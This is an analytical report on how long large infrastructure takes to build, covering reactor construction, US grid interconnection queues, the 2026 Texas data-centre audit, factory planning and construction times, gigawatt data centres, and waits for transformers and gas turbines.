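In early 2023, Ritchie projected that each of the two new reactors at Vogtle in the United States would take about 120 months to build, and the second did not come online until 2024. Flamanville 3 in France was on track to take about 200 months. A Chinese company built Zhangzhou 2, also a large reactor, in 62 months, about half the time projected for each Vogtle reactor and a third of the time projected for Flamanville 3.

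Almost everything differs in these comparisons, including the design, the regulator, the suppliers and the workers' experience, so they can't show which factor made the difference. Comparisons within one country are more informative because at least some of these factors stay the same.

The first two reactors at Vogtle, built in the 1970s and 1980s, took 130 months each, slightly longer than Ritchie's projection for the new pair. American reactors in the earliest period of the IAEA table averaged 59 months, about as long as Zhangzhou 2. India built the third reactor at Kaiga in five years in the early 2000s, but took more than 13 years to build Rajasthan 7. South Korea's three newest reactors each took more than eight years, according to ENR, although the country's average had been under six years for decades. South Korea kept building reactors, so a long break from building is a poor explanation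 for its slower construction, though it may have slowed construction in the United States.

The Chinese record shows that about five years is achievable for an organisation that already has trained crews, a settled design and experienced suppliers. A country that lacks these and wants to expand quickly would also have to count the time needed to acquire them, which the Chinese record doesn't show.

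### Waiting for a grid connection

In the United States, a developer who wants to connect a power plant to the grid applies to the grid operator and joins the interconnection queue, the list of projects waiting for studies and permission. The operator's engineers simulate the grid with the new plant on it. If a line or transformer would overload, they work out what equipment to add and how much the developer must pay. The equipment is then designed and priced in a more detailed study. If the developer agrees to pay, it signs an interconnection agreement with the operator and can then build the plant, test it and begin selling power.

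Developers can withdraw at any point, and one withdrawal can raise costs for other developers or delay their projects. Suppose ten plants share a $100 million upgrade and each owes $10 million. If five withdraw and the grid still needs the upgrade, the other five owe $20 million each, and some may then withdraw too. If the grid no longer needs it, the engineers have to repeat their study. *Queued Up* (Rand, Manderlink and colleagues, 2025), an annual survey by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, found that more than a third of the 2024 withdrawals whose stage was known came at the last two stages.

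The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) tried to reduce this problem with Order 2023, approved in July 2023. Operators now study requests in groups and give priority to projects that are ready. Developers must control 90 percent of their site before they apply, pay larger deposits and face penalties for withdrawing. Operators also pay penalties if they finish the studies late.

The laboratory published its latest survey in July 2026. The American Public Power Association reports that projects totalling 2,061 gigawatts were seeking a connection at the end of 2025, down from a peak of nearly 2,600 two years earlier. All existing American power plants have a combined capacity of about 1,320 gigawatts. The median project that signed a connection agreement in 2025 had requested it well over three years earlier, and the median time from request to commercial operation was more than five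 years. By the end of 2025, developers had withdrawn 75 percent of the capacity they requested between 2000 and 2020, and only 13 percent was operating.

The five years cover the whole period from request to operation, not just the wait for permission. For plants completed in 2024, Rand and colleagues found a median of 55 months from request to operation, up from 22 in 2008. In a smaller sample, the median from agreement to operation was 35 months, up from 11 in 2007. Solar farms built in California since 2018 typically took more than four years after signing, largely because of permits, unfinished transmission and the search for buyers. Developers would therefore still have years of work left even if grid studies were instant.

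The national medians are probably too low. Only 72 percent of operating projects have a usable completion date, and 144 of the 264 plants in the 2024 sample were in Texas, where connections are relatively quick.

Procedure accounts for much of the time that studies take. The median wait from request to agreement is 12 months for plants below 5 megawatts and 18 months for those between 5 and 20. The wait jumps to about 30 months at 20 megawatts, where FERC's rules switch from a small-plant procedure to a large-plant one, and then hardly changes, even for plants ten times larger. If engineering difficulty determined the wait, it would presumably keep rising with plant size.

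The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, connects new plants without making them wait for upgrades to the wider network, and orders them to reduce output when lines are full. Connection agreements there have taken 23 months on average since 2010, compared with 35 for similar requests elsewhere. By the end of 2024, developers in Texas had completed 22 percent of the capacity they requested between 2000 and 2019, compared with 9 percent in California and 8 percent in New York. The drawback is that a plant may be unable to sell all its power.

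### How long the queue really is

Interconnection.fyi's *2024 to 2025 queue changes*, by the company that collects the laboratory's data, reports 2,273 gigawatts in the queue at the start of 2025. Developers added 481 gigawatts during the year, withdrew 733 and brought 50 into operation, leaving 1,971, slightly less than the laboratory's total. Little's law estimates the average time in the queue by dividing the average backlog by the amount that leaves each year. With 783 gigawatts withdrawn or brought into operation in 2025, the estimate is about 2.7 years.

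That figure is rough because the queue was shrinking, but it is close to the 35 months that the median project withdrawn in 2025 had waited. Only about 6 percent of the capacity that left the queue did so because it started operating, so the length of the queue mostly reflects how long developers take to withdraw their projects.

The queue held 253 gigawatts of gas plants at the end of 2025, up 86 percent in a year. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) reports that developers planned to add 6.3 gigawatts of gas capacity in 2026. At that pace, building all the gas plants in the queue would take 40 years. But in the past, only 17 percent of requested gas capacity had come into operation by the end of 2024. If that share holds, about 43 gigawatts of the queue will be built, which would take seven years at the 2026 pace. Many of these developers are also waiting for turbines, so faster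 connections alone might not raise the pace by much.

The reforms show signs of working. Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) found that projects withdrawn in the first half of 2026 had waited a median of 21 months, compared with 40 for those withdrawn in 2024. The company credits earlier detection of weak projects, but the median would also fall if developers had already withdrawn most of the old requests. S&P Global (2026) reports that California's queue shrank from 363 gigawatts in 2023 to 182 in 2026, and that batteries accounted for more than half of the drop.

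Signed connection agreements are better evidence of progress, because an operator can't increase them just by clearing out old requests. California and Texas each signed agreements for more than 30 gigawatts in 2025, a record for both. More than 40 percent of projects with an agreement still withdraw, so some of that capacity will never operate.

### High-voltage lines

A plant may also have to wait for a new transmission line. The SunZia line took about two years to build, but construction began about 17 years after the original idea, so close to 90 percent of the total time passed before construction. The consultancy Thunder Said Energy roughly splits the time for a range of infrastructure, including power lines, into 40 percent planning, 50 percent construction and 10 percent start-up. SunZia was unusually slow, so the share of time before construction for a typical line is probably between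 40 and 90 percent.

Crews can work on many towers of a transmission line at once, which makes construction fairly predictable. In the global study of overruns, transmission projects cost 3.6 percent less than budgeted on average. But before construction, the owner needs rights to the whole route. A single missing stretch can make the rest useless, so refusals are more likely to block a line that crosses many properties than a power plant on one site.

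### The Texas pause

Large users of electricity also need grid connections. On 3 August 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered the state's Public Utility Commission and ERCOT to audit every data centre in ERCOT's connection process before any of them could proceed. The state must refuse a connection to projects that fail to comply, according to DLA Piper's summary of the order, *Texas data center directive pauses ERCOT grid-connection progress pending audit* (2026).

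Abbott wrote that ERCOT was considering about 474 gigawatts of connection requests, more than five times its record peak demand, according to Akin Gump's *Texas Pauses Data Center Interconnections Pending Statewide Audit*. Data centres accounted for around 90 percent of that total. As with power plants, many of these projects may never be built, and the audit is partly meant to check how far along they are.

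The pause was narrower than a ban on building data centres. It did not automatically affect existing facilities, and parts of Texas outside ERCOT's grid follow a different process (Bavto 2026, *Texas Grid Audit Pauses New Data Center Approvals Across ERCOT*). The order concerned data centres, so it did not stop new power plants from connecting.

It immediately affected Batch Zero, ERCOT's joint review of large new users, for which developers had submitted about 205 gigawatts of projects, according to the law firm Bracewell (2026). ERCOT had been due to notify developers on 7 August of how it had classified their projects, but it suspended those notices, Troutman (2026) reports. ERCOT expected 250 to 300 projects to go through the audit, which would take several months, according to the Washington Examiner's *Abbott’s data center construction pause will take ‘several months’*.

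The commission later allowed ERCOT to keep processing large projects during the audit, according to the law firm Pillsbury, which still advises developers to treat the audit as a condition for connection. The audit may not delay a data centre that still needs a year of construction, but a finished one without its own power supply would have to wait the full length of any delay to its connection.

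### How China adds so much capacity

China installed an estimated 275 gigawatts of solar capacity in the first 11 months of 2025, according to RenewEconomy. That is about a fifth of the capacity of all American power plants, and more than five times the capacity that came online from the entire American grid-connection queue in the whole year. A gigawatt of solar produces perhaps a sixth as much electricity as a gigawatt of nuclear, so the new solar would produce about as much as 46 gigawatts of reactors, slightly more than China has under construction.

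China can add solar power at this pace without building each farm unusually fast, as long as it has enough panels, crews, land and grid connections to run thousands of projects at once. It was adding about 300 gigawatts a year. If its projects took 21 months from the start of construction, as Australian ones do, about 525 gigawatts would have to be under construction at any time. At 34 megawatts each, the average for solar projects outside the rich countries of the OECD, the 275 gigawatts would be about 8,000 separate projects.

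China's nuclear expansion also depends on building many reactors at once. Its median construction time since 1990 is just under six years, close to the world median for reactors begun since then. But bne IntelliNews' *Nuclear generation hits fresh record as Asia drives expansion* reports that China has 37 reactors under construction, compared with 64 in service. If each takes five and a half years, China will finish about seven a year on average.

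Few of these Chinese reactors have opened yet. RenewEconomy reports that China added 2.5 gigawatts of nuclear capacity in 2025, while the EIA, quoted in Human Progress' *China's nuclear power capacity nearly doubled since 2016*, gives 1.1 gigawatts, about the size of one large reactor. The World Nuclear Association also counts one new Chinese reactor that year. Chinese companies started building nine more in 2025, which would join the grid in 2030 or 2031 if they took as long to build as Zhangzhou 2.

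Companies worldwide started building 11 reactors in 2025. The World Nuclear Association estimates that to triple nuclear capacity by 2050, they would have to start about six times as many each year by the mid-2030s, or more than 60 a year. Even at Zhangzhou's pace, the reactors started in the first full year at that rate would not reach the grid until about 2040.

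## Project-level data on factories and large buildings

A large American factory takes a little over two years to build, about as long as the construction stage of an average mine. The whole project, from idea to opening, is much shorter for a factory because its owner has no ore body to find and usually spends one or two years on planning, whereas a mine takes 13 years to reach construction.

### From announcement to completion

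*The Facts About Time* (Koeva Brooks, 2000) used newspaper and trade-journal articles to collect construction dates for new plants owned by companies in Compustat, a database of company accounts. The average lead time was around two years in most industries. It did not change with the business cycle and generally did not depend on project size. Only 9 percent of the firms delayed or abandoned a plant.

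That 9 percent looks low compared with the global sample of energy projects, which took 40 percent longer than planned. The data come from press reports, which may explain part of the difference. A company tends to announce a plant once it is fairly sure of building it, so many failed plans are never reported. Journalists are also more likely to report a planned opening date than a delay of a few months. The two-year average therefore describes plants whose owners had already decided to build, and it may be somewhat too short.

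*Time-to-Plan Lags for Commercial Construction Projects* (Millar, Oliner and Sichel, 2012) reports that older surveys of American industry found similar times. *K Wasn't Built in a Day* (Fernandes and Rigato, 2025) uses a much larger sample from India, taken from a database that follows construction projects from announcement onward. The table compares the results.

| Projects | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
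|---|---|---|---|
| US industrial plants and additions (Mayer, 1960) | Start of planning | Completion | Mean 22 months (7 planning, 15 building) |
| Industrial projects (Krainer, 1968) | Approval by the company's board | Completion | Usually 2 to 3 years |
| Plants in the Koeva Brooks sample | Public announcement | End of construction | Mean about 2 years |
| Projects of all kinds in India | Public announcement | Completion | Median 2.5 years, mean about 3.5 |

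The Indian projects include railways and irrigation canals, which pull the average up. Manufacturing was among the fastest sectors. But the times cover only the 42,691 completed projects, out of about 107,000. Many of the others were still under construction, and the database's compilers had lost track of about 30 percent of all projects. Including these projects would probably raise the average.

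### Construction times for American factories

The US Census Bureau surveys project owners every month, from the start of construction to completion, about the work done. Its *Average Number of Months from Start to Completion for Private Nonresidential Construction* covers projects completed in 2024 and 2025. Manufacturing projects of all sizes took 11.3 months on average. Those worth between $10 million and $100 million took 18.4 months, and those worth $100 million or more took 27.7. Large office buildings took about as long as these large factories, averaging 28.8 months, while large hospitals took longer, averaging 35.2.

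Earlier editions put all projects of $10 million or more in one class. The table gives their figures for manufacturing.

| Completed in | Average months, $10 million or more | Average value, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–2016 | 20.1 | 77.8 |
| 2017–2018 | 18.7 | 45.1 |
| 2018–2019 | 18.7 | 46.2 |
| 2019–2020 | 18.8 | 44.1 |
| 2020–2021 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| 2021–2022 | 17.9 | 48.5 |

The newest edition splits projects above $10 million into two classes, divided at $100 million, so the two must be combined for comparison with earlier editions. In 2024–2025, the lower class averaged 18.4 months and the upper class 27.7 months. The combined average would be 19.3 months if one in ten of these projects cost more than $100 million, or 20.3 months if one in five did. A share of one in ten would match the average project value in 2021–2022 if projects in the lower class averaged about $27 million.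 Large factories therefore took about as long to build in 2024–2025 as they did ten years earlier, and perhaps a month or two longer than in 2021–2022.

Inflation could hide a small slowdown. A factory that cost $8 million in 2016 might cost more than $10 million today, so the top cost class now includes some smaller, quicker projects. The averages also come from samples, so a one-month difference between editions could be due to chance.

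The sampling method avoids the truncation that affects the mining averages. According to the Census Bureau's *Construction Length of Total Time Statistics Methodology*, the sample covers projects that finished within the two years, regardless of when they started. But averages of completed projects are still too short during a boom. Suppose half of all factories take one year to build and half take four, so the true average is 2.5 years. If the number of starts grows 20 percent a year, far fewer factories were started four years ago than one year ago. Four-year factories then make up only 37 percent of today's completions, and the measured average falls to 2.1 years.

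Owners spend most of the money well before a project is finished. The Census Bureau reports that, for all private nonresidential projects worth $100 million or more, owners had put 52 percent of the value in place 12 months after the month of start and 88 percent after 24 months. The average dollar was spent about 14 months after the start. Since these projects take 28 months on average, the average dollar is tied up for about 14 months before completion, or half the construction time. Some growth calculations should use this shorter lag.

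### Do larger plants take longer?

Larger projects took clearly longer in the Indian and American data, although Koeva Brooks found little effect of size. Fernandes and Rigato found that a project costing 1 percent more took 0.18 percent longer. At that rate, a project that costs ten times as much takes about 50 percent longer (10 to the power of 0.18 is 1.51). The relationship was nearly as strong among projects in the same industry.

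The Census figures for manufacturing give a similar result. Projects between $5 million and $10 million took 12.2 months. If their typical cost was $7 million, the average project in the top class cost 34 times as much and took 2.3 times as long, or about 0.23 percent more time for each 1 percent of cost. The plants in the Koeva Brooks sample may have been too similar in size for the effect to appear, or companies may have announced round numbers such as two years for plants of different sizes.

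Steelworks, aluminium smelters, chemical plants and gas-liquefaction plants can cost billions of dollars, compared with an average of $238 million in the top Census class. Extending the two relationships to a $5 billion plant, 21 times that average, gives a construction time of 48 to 56 months. This is a rough guide at best, because it assumes that a pattern among ordinary factories holds for far more expensive plants. Cost is also a poor measure of size, since delays can raise it.

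Construction time also depends on how much the owner wants to finish early. From 2015, audits by India's central bank forced some commercial banks to set aside more money against bad loans, leaving them less to lend. Fernandes and Rigato compared companies that relied heavily on these banks with companies that relied on them less. The more exposed companies started fewer new projects but finished existing ones sooner, presumably because they needed the income. A typical difference in exposure (one standard deviation) raised the chance of completion in any given period by 6 percent. If that applied throughout a project of three and a half years, it would save between two and three months. The results don't show how much time an owner with unlimited funds could save.

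### The planning stage

Construction times leave out the design work and approvals that come first. The best data on these earlier stages come from commercial buildings. Millar and colleagues measured the time from the hiring of an architect to the start of construction for 82,303 projects between 1999 and 2010. They used a database whose field staff track offices, hotels, shops and warehouses through planning and construction.

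Planning took an average of 17 months. Weighting projects by cost, so that a $100 million building counted ten times as much as a $10 million one, raised the average to more than 28 months. Planning times grew by three to four months over the period and were longest in California and the Northeast. These figures exclude some early work. Among about 5,500 projects with an earlier record, the developer had announced the building an average of eight months before planning began.

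*On Commercial Construction Activity's Long and Variable Lags* (Glancy, Kurtzman and Loewenstein, 2024) analyzes newer data from the same source and reports shorter times. Projects averaged about 1.5 years in planning and another 1.5 years in construction when weighted by value, and a little under a year in each stage without weighting. The planning average includes only projects that reached construction. Millar and colleagues also included projects that were still waiting, treating them as censored, and adjusted for field staff checking on projects only every six months. The newer data also include apartment buildings and run to 2022. These differences probably account for much of the gap, so the shorter planning time is not good evidence that planning has become faster.

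Developers abandoned nearly half of the projects in planning, according to the June 2025 revision of *Shovel Ready Projects and Commercial Construction Activity's Long and Variable Lags* (Glancy, Kurtzman and Loewenstein, 2024). Once construction began, they completed more than 99 percent, according to the earlier version. A 10 percent rise in property prices during the first year of planning was associated with an increase of 6 to 12 percentage points in the chance of completion.

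When demand rises, developers can go ahead with plans they would otherwise have abandoned. Glancy and colleagues found that construction responded more strongly to higher prices in cities with more projects in planning, because developers could start these without waiting for new designs. But if developers normally abandon half their plans, going ahead with all of them would at most double construction starts, and some of the abandoned projects were probably not worth building at any realistic price. More than doubling starts would have to wait for new plans.

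These results apply only in part to factories. The most similar commercial buildings are warehouses, which took an average of 12 months to plan. Developers abandoned 30 percent of warehouse projects. A factory needs the same site work and building design, but its owner also has to design a production process, choose machinery and often obtain pollution permits, so planning should take longer. Abandonment may be less common, since manufacturers usually build for their own use, while many commercial developers depend on finding tenants. The 9 percent figure from Koeva Brooks is consistent with this, but it also leaves out plans that companies dropped before announcing them.

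Mayer found in 1960 that planning industrial plants took only seven months. This is the most direct measurement for factories, but it is more than 60 years old and includes additions to existing plants. If planning for factories has lengthened as it did for commercial buildings after 1999, seven months is too short for a large plant today.

### From a finished building to full output

A factory may still need machinery after its building is finished, and may still produce very little once the machinery is in place. Engineers call a plant mechanically complete when crews have installed and checked its equipment, before production starts to ramp up.

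Ramp-up can be slow in plants where material passes through many steps in a fixed order. A battery factory, for example, coats metal foil, cuts it, assembles it into cells, fills the cells with liquid and charges them. If 90 percent of the product passes inspection at each of these five steps, only 59 percent passes all of them (0.9 to the fifth power). If 98 percent passes at each step, 90 percent passes all five. A similar calculation applies to breakdowns in a steel or chemical plant, because a stoppage in one unit can stop the units that depend on it.

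If a plant's output rises steadily from zero to the rated level over two years, the plant produces one year's worth of full output in that time. The owner loses as much production as if the plant had opened a year late and run at full capacity immediately. In an industry that needs the output to build more factories, a slow ramp-up delays expansion as much as a construction delay half as long.

### Data centres at gigawatt scale

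Data centres provide the most detailed recent record of large projects reaching capacity in stages. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, uses satellite images, permits and company statements to date three events at the largest American sites: the start of land clearing or construction, the first sign of operation, and the point at which total power reaches one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Epoch AI assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, unless cooling or power equipment is still missing.

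The first results relied heavily on forecasts. In November 2025, before any data center site had reached a gigawatt, Epoch AI (2025) reported that sites of that size could take two years or less. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives a range of just over one year to about 3.6 years from construction to operation. In May 2026, Quartz (2026) reported that Epoch AI expected five sites, each run by a different company, to reach a gigawatt that year.

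The latest figures in Epoch AI's *Data Centers* allow a partial check on that forecast. They give IT power, which is the capacity available to the computers. To estimate total power, Epoch AI by default multiplies IT power by about 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and by 1.4 for others, according to its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The table applies both multipliers to each site.

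| Site and chip owner | IT power, megawatts | Estimated total power, megawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,500–1,740 |
| New Carlisle, Amazon | 1,037 | 1,240–1,450 |
| Abilene, Oracle | 824 | 990–1,150 |
| Prometheus, Meta | 676 | 810–950 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Microsoft | 636 | 760–890 |

Two sites have clearly passed a gigawatt of total power, a third is at or near it, and the other two are probably below it. The estimates are uncertain, and Epoch AI expects about 80 percent of its IT power figures to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

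Colossus 2, in Memphis, was the fastest. Its builders began clearing land next to an existing building in February 2025 and had 239 megawatts of IT power running by October, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. They reached 490 megawatts in April 2026 and 946 in June. If total power is 1.4 times IT power, the site passed one gigawatt in total between April and June, 13 to 16 months after land clearing began. Quartz reported a target of 12 months. Epoch AI expects the site to reach its full 1,531 megawatts of IT power in early 2027. That would be two years after land clearing began, three times as long as the first 239 megawatts took.

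OpenAI's Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, took longer. Land clearing began in June 2024, according to Cleanview, a market-data company. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* reports that the site had 824 megawatts of IT power by 1 November 2026, 29 months after clearing began.

As with SunZia, the lead time for the data center campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, depends on which start and end dates are used. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* dates land clearing to February 2024, while DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) dates construction to September 2024. Seven buildings were running about 14 months after land clearing began, or seven months after the construction date. DataCenterNews reports that the campus was fully operational in October 2025. But Epoch AI expects its current IT power to almost double by 2028, at least four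 years after land clearing started.

These sites do not fit the relationships between cost and construction time found for ordinary factories. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that a gigawatt of server power typically costs $14 billion, excluding computing hardware. At that price, the first 946 megawatts of Colossus 2 would have cost about $13 billion without that hardware. The factory relationships would imply five to six years of construction, about four times the actual time. Part of the reason, as with solar farms, is that crews can install many identical servers, chillers and power units at once.

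The sample also favours projects that go well. Epoch AI includes a planned data centre only if construction has started and the project has a good chance of completion. Its build times exclude site selection, design and most of the negotiations over power, all of which a new developer would have to go through. Colossus 2 shortened its wait for electricity by using gas turbines across the state border in Mississippi.

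### Construction labour

A shortage of skilled workers can slow individual projects or stop them from starting. The evidence that it slows them is weak. The average American apartment building completed in 2023 took 19.9 months from authorization to completion, according to FEA's *Average Time to Complete a Multifamily Building in 2023*, a trade summary of Census data. The average rose by 2.3 months in 2022 and hardly changed in 2023. The National Association of Home Builders blames a shortage of skilled labour and supply problems, but the completion times alone can't show how much each contributed.

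Large factories do not show the same slowdown. Their average construction time fell from 19.0 months for projects completed in 2020–2021 to 17.9 months for those completed in 2021–2022. Factory owners may have outbid home builders for workers, or factories and homes may use different trades.

Average construction times can also stay steady while a labour shortage severely limits how many factories are completed. Suppose a region has enough electricians for ten factories at a time, and each factory needs them for two years. The region completes five factories a year. If companies try to build 20 at once and share the electricians equally, each factory takes four years and the Census average doubles. If ten of the companies instead wait for crews before breaking ground, the average stays at two years, because the Census counts only the time after construction starts. The region still completes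 five factories a year in both cases.

### An estimate for a large plant

The estimate below, in months, is for an American factory costing between $100 million and a few hundred million dollars. It adds the Census average for construction time to each of three figures for planning time. Planning ends when construction starts, so the sum does not count any month twice.

| Planning figure used | Planning | Construction | Total |
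|---|---|---|---|
| Mayer's industrial plants | 7 | 28 | 35 |
| Commercial buildings that reached construction, weighted by value | 18 | 28 | 46 |
| Commercial buildings including those still waiting, weighted by cost | 28 | 28 | 56 |

The middle figure, just under four years, is the most reasonable single estimate of the average, with a plausible range of three to five years. Mayer's seven months is probably out of date, and the 28-month figure gives great weight to the most expensive commercial projects. The two-year average from Koeva Brooks is consistent with this estimate. It counts from the announcement, when some planning is already done, and would fit a smaller plant that breaks ground six months later and takes 18 months to build.

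Times for individual plants vary much more than the average does. In the commercial data, the standard deviation is about 16 months for planning and 12 for construction. If the two vary independently, the standard deviation of the total is the square root of 16² + 12², or 20 months. It would be larger if projects that are slow to plan also tend to be slow to build, which is probably true of large projects. A total of two and a half or five and a half years would therefore not be unusual. Crash programmes such as Tesla's factory in Shanghai have been faster than that, and a multibillion-dollar process plant could take longer.

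The estimate stops at the end of construction, so if ramp-up took one or two years, a factory would reach full output between five and six years after planning began. A company that already had a site, a design and permits would need only the 28 months for construction, plus the ramp-up. But if it ordered its transformer several months after breaking ground, the factory could be finished but without power until the transformer arrived.

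## Order books for transformers and gas turbines

An owner can expect to finish a large American factory about 28 months after breaking ground, but may then have to wait for the transformer. Transformers and gas turbines are long-lead items for many power plants, factories and data centres, and manufacturers have already sold years of future output. The evidence on these waits is newer than the records of finished projects, and most of it comes from quotes, surveys of buyers and company order books, which show promised delivery dates rather than actual ones.

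### Making a large transformer

A transformer has two coils of copper wire around a shared steel core. Alternating current in one coil magnetizes the core, and the changing magnetism produces a voltage in the other. The voltages are in the same ratio as the numbers of turns, so a generator step-up transformer that raises a power plant's output from 20,000 volts to 400,000 needs 20 times as many turns in its high-voltage coil as in its low-voltage coil.

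Manufacturers design most large transformers for a single buyer. Engineers design the core, coils and cooling to suit the buyer's voltages and site, and the buyer approves the drawings. Workers then cut sheets of grain-oriented electrical steel, each about a quarter of a millimetre thick, and stack and clamp them to form the core. Steelmakers process this steel so that its crystals line up and it magnetizes easily in one direction, which reduces the energy lost as heat.

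Meanwhile, winders make the coils. A machine turns a large cylinder while they guide paper-wrapped copper onto it, fit spacers so that oil can flow through, and join the conductors. One coil can take weeks. A crane lowers the coils onto the core, and the assembly then dries for days in a heated vacuum chamber, because paper absorbs water from the air and damp insulation fails at high voltage. Workers then seal the assembly in a steel tank and fill the tank with oil, which insulates and cools the coils and core.

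Makers have to test each large transformer individually, according to CWIEME Berlin, an industry trade fair. Engineers apply voltages well above the transformer's rating, including pulses that imitate lightning. If the insulation fails, workers have to open the tank to repair it, which can take months. The largest transformers weigh several hundred tonnes, so hauliers move them by barge, on special rail wagons or on trailers with dozens of axles, usually without their oil. Crews then refill and retest them on site.

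Delivery times from less busy factories set an upper limit on how long a transformer takes to design and build, because they include any time spent in the queue. Buyers waited about 50 weeks on average in 2021. The Chinese maker JSHP Transformer has delivered 765-kilovolt units, which are among the largest, to the United States within a year, according to Power Peak Digest's *Global transformer supply constraints show signs of easing*. Design and manufacture therefore probably take less than a year even for a very large unit. If so, a buyer who waits 128 weeks, the average for power transformers in 2025, spends at least 76 of them in the queue.

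### Two to three years, or four?

Wood Mackenzie, an energy consultancy, surveys the orders of American utilities and developers. *Supply shortages and an inflexible market*, by its analysts Chopra and Boucher, puts the average wait for a transformer at about 50 weeks in 2021 and 120 weeks in 2024. *4 years into a difficult transformers market in the US*, by their colleague Schwartz, gives about 150 weeks for 2024, probably because that figure covers only power transformers and generator step-up units. Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025) reports 128 weeks for power transformers in the second quarter of 2025, ten weeks less than in the first quarter, and 143 weeks for step-up units. POWER Magazine's *Transformers in 2026* gives 144 weeks for step-up units.

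The 2026 estimates are less precise. In the spring, Wood Mackenzie put the wait for data-centre power equipment, including transformers, at 18 to 36 months, according to E&E News' *Data centers to triple US power equipment market to $65B*. Rystad Energy, another consultancy, estimates the wait for power transformers in Europe and North America at two to three years, about twice as long as in 2019. Rystad's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* (2026) puts waits in May at more than 12 months for most units and more than 24 for the largest.

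| Date | Equipment | Wait in weeks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Transformers, average | about 50 | Chopra and Boucher |
| 2024 | Transformers, average | about 120 | Chopra and Boucher |
| 2024 | Power and step-up transformers | about 150 | Schwartz |
| Second quarter of 2025 | Power transformers | 128 | Wood Mackenzie |
| Second quarter of 2025 | Step-up transformers | 143–144 | Wood Mackenzie, POWER Magazine |
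| Spring 2026 | Data-centre power equipment | 78–156 | E&E News |
| May 2026 | Largest power transformers | more than 104 | Rystad Energy |

Waits rose steeply until 2024 and have probably changed little since. Rystad also found that lead times largely stopped growing over the past year. *It Can Take Three Years to Replace a Giant Grid Transformer*, from the newsletter Energy News Beat, puts the wait for step-up units above 160 weeks in early 2026. That would be a new high, but it deserves less weight than the surveys.

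The often-quoted four-year wait for a transformer describes extreme cases. PwC analysts cited by pv magazine say that waits for high-capacity units have reached "as long as four years", and National Law Review's *The Grid's Bottleneck Isn't Just Money. It's Materials* (2026) gives three or four years "in some cases". Headlines sometimes omit that qualification. *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports averages of 128 and 144 weeks, or about 2.5 and 2.8 years, and presents them as current although the survey behind them was more than a year old.

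With an average wait, a power transformer ordered on the day construction starts on the 28-month factory would arrive about six weeks after the building is finished. A four-year wait would leave the finished building without power for 20 months.

Some sellers say that buyers could avoid the long wait. Patrick Tarver, who owns a transformer brokerage, told POWER Magazine that there is no shortage and that he can deliver a standard substation transformer 12 to 14 months after the buyer approves the drawings. He blames utilities' approved-supplier lists for excluding other makers, and says that talk of scarcity is "all exaggerated to drive pricing". Tarver profits from new customers, and his estimate leaves out the time spent on design. But the reported JSHP deliveries fit his account, and the large makers have their own interest in high prices. Utilities may also have good reasons for their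 lists, such as testing standards, cybersecurity and rules on domestic content. The surveys therefore measure the wait at suppliers that American buyers are willing or allowed to use, which may be longer than the wait at other factories with spare capacity.

### Why small transformers became easier to get

Distribution transformers, which lower the voltage for streets and buildings, once took almost as long to get as large units. According to EEPower's *Transformer supply chain woes persist as energy demand grows* (2025), the wait peaked at more than 100 weeks in 2023 and had fallen to 30 weeks by the second quarter of 2025. Schwartz attributes the early improvement in pole-mounted units to utilities buying heavily in 2022 and 2023, then ordering less because they had stock to use up.

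For waits to fall this fast, factories had to receive far fewer orders, produce much more, or do some of both. Suppose a factory makes 100 units a week and has 10,000 on order, a wait of 100 weeks, and the wait falls to 30 weeks two years later. If output stays the same, the backlog has to shrink to 3,000, which means new orders have to drop to about 33 a week. If output rises by half, new orders can stay near 100 a week. Some of both probably happened, since utilities also turned to foreign suppliers. Industrial News' *Can the US catch up to transformer demand?* reports that imports would make up half of American distribution transformers in 2025.

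Small transformers suit this kind of recovery because makers build them in large numbers to repeated designs, so a new supplier can start quickly and a utility can store the surplus. A utility can hold a few large spares, but it can't stockpile large units that only one site can use. Even so, waits for pad-mounted transformers, small units that sit in a steel box on the ground, rose in the second quarter of 2025, and Wood Mackenzie expected the shortage of three-phase models to worsen as data centres and factories bought more.

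### GE Vernova's queue

A gas turbine compresses air, burns gas in it and uses the hot exhaust to turn a shaft, which drives a generator. GE Vernova, which General Electric spun off in 2024, is one of three companies that dominate the market for large ones. In mid-2026, GE Vernova (2026) reported 116 gigawatts of orders and slot reservations, and planned to make 24 gigawatts a year by 2028. Dividing the backlog by the throughput gives

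116 / 24 ≈ 4.8 years,

which agrees with the company's own delivery dates. Martucci (2026), in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*, reports that it was taking reservations for 2031.

The five-year wait assumes a higher output than the factories had reached. Jaffe (2026) reports in *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars* that GE Vernova shipped three gigawatts in the second quarter, or 12 a year at that pace. At that rate, 116 gigawatts would take almost ten years. Shipments vary between quarters, but the five-year wait depends on the company raising its output as planned, to an annual pace of 20 gigawatts in the third quarter of 2026, 24 in 2028 and perhaps 30 in 2030.

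GE Vernova's backlog had grown to 122 gigawatts by the end of September, according to Boursorama's *GE Vernova : réaction glaciale de Wall Street malgré de solides résultats* (2026), and the company expects at least 130 by the end of the year. The table shows the estimated wait for a buyer who joins the queue at each date, assuming the company makes 22 gigawatts in 2027 and, if it expands further, 27 in 2029.

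| Buyer joins | Backlog (GW) | Wait if output stays at 24 GW a year from 2028 | Wait if output rises to 30 GW in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 116 | 5.0 years | 4.6 years |
| End of September 2026 | 122 | 5.2 years | 4.7 years |
| End of 2026 (forecast) | 130 | 5.5 years | 4.9 years |

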